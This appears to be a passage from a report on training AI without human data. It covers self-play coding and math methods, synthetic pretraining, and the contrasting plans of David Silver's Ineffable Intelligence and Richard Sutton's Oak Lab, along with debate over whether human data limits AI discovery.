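In Absolute Zero, a coding model with 7 billion parameters practised only on programs it wrote itself, and gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5 on programming tests. The "zero" refers to the data in this last stage of training, which included no human-written problems. The gain was large, but it was greater for larger pretrained models, and people still supplied the pretrained model, the programming language, the three types of task and the rule for rewarding new tasks.

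Programs suit this method because a computer can run them. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues presented later in 2025, applied a similar idea to problems whose answers can't be checked directly. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, and another copy answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the first copy gets the highest reward when about half the answers match it. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But the problems became harder, and after three rounds the most common answer was right only 63% of the time, down from 79%. A Go program avoids this because the rules determine who won, however strong the players are.

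### Pretraining on data that no person wrote

All the systems described so far began with a model pretrained on human text. Some researchers have tried to replace part of that text with patterns that a computer can generate without limit.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. Their strings resembled several kinds of brackets that open and close in overlapping patterns. A billion-parameter model trained briefly on these strings and then on ordinary text predicted text as accurately as a model trained only on ordinary text, using 33% fewer tokens in total. The brackets contain no facts about the world, but they apparently teach a network to track how distant parts of a sequence depend on each other, which human language also requires. The researchers chose this formal language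 for that reason, so it was a hint about the structure of language, and the model still needed a great deal of human text afterwards.

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) used cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that all update together by a simple rule, with each cell's next state depending only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict how different automata would develop, then trained them further on simple reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Networks that started with complex automata did better than those that started with very regular ones, and often better than those that started with the most chaotic ones. So data without human content can prepare a network for other tasks, if the data have enough structure to be worth learning. But people still chose the later tasks and supplied the examples.

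In both cases a network then learned from examples. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, came closer to repeating R1-Zero's training without human text. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of moves in an artificial grammar, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final symbol. Because they had written the grammar, they knew exactly what the model had seen and could check every move it made.

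In this grammar, one rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another might let it replace "bc" with "a". The model could then shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The hardest problems needed more of these replacements than could fit within the maximum answer length, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. Early in training, it only got better at single moves. Later it began to combine them, such as by going straight from "bae" to "a", and by about step 12,500 these combinations were more common than single moves. They had not been among the moves in pretraining, and nobody had rewarded them directly.

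The researchers compared this with a simpler method, in which the model imitated its own successful attempts. The imitating model learned faster at first but then stopped improving, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. An attempt can contain an invalid move and still happen to end in the right place, and imitation copies the whole attempt, including the invalid move. Reinforcement learning also learns from failed attempts, so it discourages moves that appear more often in those than in successful ones.

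Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that had learned from human text. After reinforcement learning on simplifying logical circuits, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters needed at most 16 attempts to produce valid short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. Together with Sun and colleagues' puzzle results, this makes it hard to argue that reward can only bring out what a model already does.

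The artificial grammar also shows that training with reward can build new procedures out of old ones without human text. But the model first had to learn the old ones in a suitable form during pretraining. Changing how often the pretraining chains combined several shortening moves changed which strategies emerged later. The researchers also made 60% of the practice problems short enough to solve with ordinary moves, so the model could earn rewards from the start.

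The grammar could not provide breadth. A model trained only on strings of letters has nothing to build on when given a geometry problem or a faulty program. R1-Zero's base model was trained on a body of text that included mathematics, computer code and people correcting their own mistakes, and no artificial data in these experiments came close to replacing that.

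## Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab: the attempt at general AI without human data

David Silver thinks a machine can acquire broad knowledge from its own experience instead of from human text. At DeepMind he led reinforcement learning research and worked on AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without learning from human games. His new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build general intelligence in the same way. Richard Sutton, who once taught him, has co-founded Oak Lab, a Toronto company with a similar aim but a different plan.

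### The two plans

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, this was the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes it as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn by reinforcement in simulated worlds, without human data.

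The company has since been adding computing power and staff. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, invested in it and offers access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports a deal for more computing power. In September, Kahn reported six senior hires. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, had led the DiscoRL research, in which a machine discovered its own learning rule. Another, Wojciech Czarnecki, had studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete. By early December, Ineffable had announced no experimental results.

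Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, which also hopes to build general AI, but they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. Their main complaint about language models is that the models stop learning once released. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed compares this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet.

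A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it already knows, because an update that suits one new example can damage everything else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it curable, partly by giving every parameter its own step size:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

This is ordinary gradient descent except that each parameter has its own step size, η<sub>i</sub>. A parameter with a tiny η<sub>i</sub> hardly changes, so it keeps what it has stored. The learner has to work out the step sizes itself. IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, does this by checking whether successive examples push a parameter in the same direction. If they do, its step size grows. If the direction keeps alternating, the pushes are probably noise, and the step size shrinks. Oak Lab's first research post, which Constantin (2026) covers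 in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, compares a method called NetworkIDBD with standard gradient descent on noisy experience. This comparison tests only one component of the plan.

Sutton's other remedy is to keep adding artificial neurons with random connections, so that training can strengthen the useful ones. An ordinary network gets its random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up. The remedy therefore adds a little variation and selection to gradient descent.

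Sutton outlined the complete design in a 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. The agent constructs a feature, makes achieving it a subtask, learns a way to do so, learns to predict what happens when it does, and uses the prediction in planning. A household robot might notice that cupboards can be open or shut, practise opening them, learn that this usually reveals plates, and then treat "open the cupboard" as a single step in a plan to lay the table.

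If this works, an Oak agent will set its own milestones, which removes a hint that the Minecraft programs depended on. For those programs, DeepMind's researchers wrote the list of eleven items that led to a diamond. Sutton said in the interview that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and plans with it. MuZero had already done both, but Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions the system has discovered for itself. That is more plausible, because MuZero planned one move at a time.

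### Why Sutton and Silver distrust human knowledge

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern that occurred several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning, two general methods that improve as computers get cheaper. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture how masters think lost out to Deep Blue, which used massive search to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton describes similar patterns in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that people should build into AI only the methods for finding knowledge.

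These examples are real, but less clear-cut than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue's engineers, for instance, also worked with grandmasters to improve how it judged positions. Sutton concedes in the essay that human knowledge helps in the short term, which supports the mildest version of the hypothesis, that hints make learning faster. He disputes their value in the long run. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice researchers who were fond of human knowledge had neglected learning.

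He thinks language models illustrate both halves of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computing, as the essay recommends. But they rely on data from the internet, which is finite, and he expects this to limit them eventually.

Silver and Sutton developed this into a forecast in their 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience". They argue that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that by definition it doesn't contain new theorems and inventions. Future agents would act in the world and learn from the results over long streams of experience instead of short conversations. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises their prediction that experience will eventually far outpace the human data used to train today's systems.

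One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a system can go far beyond the data it began with, but it isn't evidence that AlphaProof could have succeeded without the human proofs.

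Sutton also argues that imitation plays a smaller part in natural learning than people suppose. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed adds that if he moved his tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. Children do have to find the movements themselves, but the spoken word is still a hint in this report's sense, because the child hears the correct sound and can keep trying until their own matches it.

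### Disagreement over simulation

Silver and Sutton agree that AI should learn from experience, but disagree about where that experience should come from. Ineffable plans to use simulated worlds. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", and his reasons apply to most simulations too.

He and Javed start from the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One argument for it is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex minds cannot model each other completely, so neither can completely model a world that includes both. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which an agent is limited in this way whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment. A program that someone writes to simulate the world is smaller than the world itself, and leaves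 out what other people are thinking and how the motors of a particular robot wear down.

Javed objects that simulations depend on experts. To train a simulated drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, someone would first have to understand echolocation well enough to simulate it, while a real drone could start collecting echoes immediately. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation with good results, Javed replied that their engineers had kept comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. He would rather have the agent do this work. An Oak agent would learn a simulator from its own experience, plan with it, and correct it whenever its predictions were wrong.

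This is a serious problem if the simulation has to teach facts about the world, but less so if it only has to teach an agent how to learn. DiscoRL's rule came from Atari games and still worked in very different environments, so what an agent learns in a small world can sometimes be useful outside it. Simulation is also faster and safer than practice in the real world, advantages that Sutton's plan lacks. But much of what the hide-and-seek agents learned in simulation was of little use even for other tasks in the same arena.

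The two companies also differ about human data, which matters more for the hypothesis. Silver wants to exclude it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards, and that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture. Sutton expects people to copy a trained agent rather than start each one from nothing. Ineffable's plan is the stricter test of whether machines need human hints. If Oak Lab builds a generally intelligent agent after letting it read the internet, the result will provide little evidence on that question.

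### Does human data set a ceiling?

Silver excludes human data because he thinks it limits what a system can become. "We want to go beyond what humans know," he said in a podcast that Kahn (2026) quotes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Human data could limit a language model in two ways. The model learns from what people have written, which contains their mistakes and omits what they have not discovered. Later in training, people often judge its answers and may reject a good idea because it looks wrong to them.

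Kahn illustrates the second danger with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Human judges might have trained AlphaGo never to play it. However, the version of AlphaGo that found the move had first learned to imitate human experts. It surpassed them because self-play and search evaluated its moves by whether they led to wins. Move 37 is therefore a poor argument against using human data, though it is a good one against relying on human judges.

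Silver illustrates the first danger with a language model trained only on text by people who think the Earth is flat. He argues that the model, with no way to test this belief against the world, will keep it.

The model's output would certainly be that the Earth was flat, since pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write. But its training text would probably also contain evidence that the Earth is round. Sailors would have mentioned that a ship's hull disappears before its mast, travellers that they saw new stars in the south, and astronomers that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is round. Greek thinkers reached the right answer from observations like these. If someone then trained the model by reinforcement learning to predict eclipses or plan long voyages, assuming a round Earth would earn it more reward than assuming a flat one. The example shows why a learner needs contact with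 the world, or at least a check that doesn't depend on opinion, but not that the learner would have been better off without the text, which supplied the reports of ships and stars.

Researchers can run a real version of this experiment by training a model only on text from before a given date and seeing whether it anticipates what came next. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping at 1911 and asking for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In 2026 Michael Hla tried something similar on a small scale, with a model trained on text from before 1900. When given the results of famous later experiments, the model sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, an idea that physicists resisted for years after 1900. Hla thought the model was too small for real reasoning, and the questions contained a large hint because a person chose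 which experiments to describe.

In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford used a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later, and asked it to write new ones. It managed some very simple programs, mostly small changes to the examples. In one case it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing an addition to a subtraction. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text. So a model can go slightly beyond the knowledge of its period, but these models are much too weak to show how far. Later knowledge is also hard to keep out of the training text, because old books come with modern introductions and libraries get dates wrong.

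The mathematical results of 2026 are much better evidence, because they came from the most capable models and answered questions nobody had been able to answer. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This was a small version of the flat-earth case, because the model had learned from texts by people who mostly expected the conjecture to be true, and it still proved the conjecture false.

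In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, after an average of three hours of computing on each, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

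None of these answers was in the training text, so human data does not confine a model to what people already know, at least in mathematics. Sutton had argued in June that generative AI could imitate but not evaluate its own output, and so could not make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He may still be right that imitation alone is not enough, but he was wrong about what systems built on language models could discover. A proof checker can provide the evaluation he said was missing by checking whether a model's argument works, and Sutton himself points out that in mathematics, as in Go, the rules are known in advance.

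Silver could reply that mathematics is a special case. Where no checker exists, as with a theory of history or the quality of a novel, people still have to judge the results, and their judgement may still limit the system. Pretraining may also be a limit, even in mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that it keeps a language model's attempts close to familiar text, so such a model may never try some approaches that a superlearner would. This can only be tested by building a superlearner and comparing the two.

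Whether a learner needs human data to start is a separate question from whether that data limits it later. In Go, human games turned out to be unnecessary, and AlphaGo Master, which learned from them, still became far stronger than any person. In mathematics, a language model needs something like pretraining to get started, but the results of 2026 show that it can then go beyond its sources. Silver's argument about a ceiling, even if it is correct, therefore gives no reason to think a system can start without human data. To support that claim he has to rely on games, which are unusually easy to learn from nothing.

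### What Ineffable would have to supply

A system with no human data can still receive many hints from people, because somebody has to design its worlds and decide what earns a reward. A recruitment page, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, indicates that Ineffable is hiring engineers to design the worlds. How much help they give will depend on details the company has not announced. A simulation with basic physics and a reward for survival would contain few hints, while one with a curriculum of puzzles would contain many more. If an agent became intelligent by working through such a curriculum, its intelligence could be due in large part to the designers.

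As a partial answer on rewards, Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper proposes taking them from measurable events in the world instead of from a person's opinion of each action. If a user asks an agent to improve his fitness, its reward might be based on his resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and his comments could adjust how much each one counts. The agent would work out for itself how to achieve the result. But the proposal suits an agent that operates among people, and a simulated world has no people to measure unless someone programs them in.

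Sutton proposes that the agent invent its own subtasks, which would replace most intermediate rewards. His five-step procedure would still be built-in structure, but it is as general as he can make it and contains no facts about particular objects such as cupboards.

The search might also need more computation than Ineffable can afford. If the company spent its entire $1.1 billion renting processors at $2 an hour, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, it would get about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution is 50 trillion times larger. Silver must therefore be counting on learning methods far more efficient than natural selection, as AlphaGo Zero's were, though it learned only Go.

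Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Javed admits that this is impossible today for the trillion parameters they have in mind, because storing them would probably take more power than that, but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton calculates that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the right algorithm would have to run on 2,000 watts now. Five years would bring only a tenfold improvement. The comparison also favors the brain, because it counts the energy a person's own learning takes, only about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, but leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain to learn.

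Language may be the hardest thing to rediscover. The deaf children in Nicaragua created a language within about twenty years, but they had human brains and one another, and a single agent in a simulation has neither. Ineffable could put many agents together, as Czarnecki has done before. The agents would then need problems they could solve only by communicating, and a reason to talk about other things too.

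Sutton plays down the difficulty. He estimates that the skilled use of language makes up 20 to 25% of intelligence, and thinks that people differ from other animals only in degree. He says a squirrel always gets into the bird feeder, whatever obstacles people put up. When his interviewer objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, he replied that proving theorems is one of the things that look advanced but are fairly easy for computers. The year's results in theorem proving support him in a sense, but the computers were running language models.

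This disagreement is not critical for Oak Lab, since its agents may learn language from people. Silver's superlearner would have to invent its own language, which nobody outside its world would understand. To tell anyone what it had discovered, it would then have to learn a human language from human examples, although by then it could study English as it would anything else in its environment.
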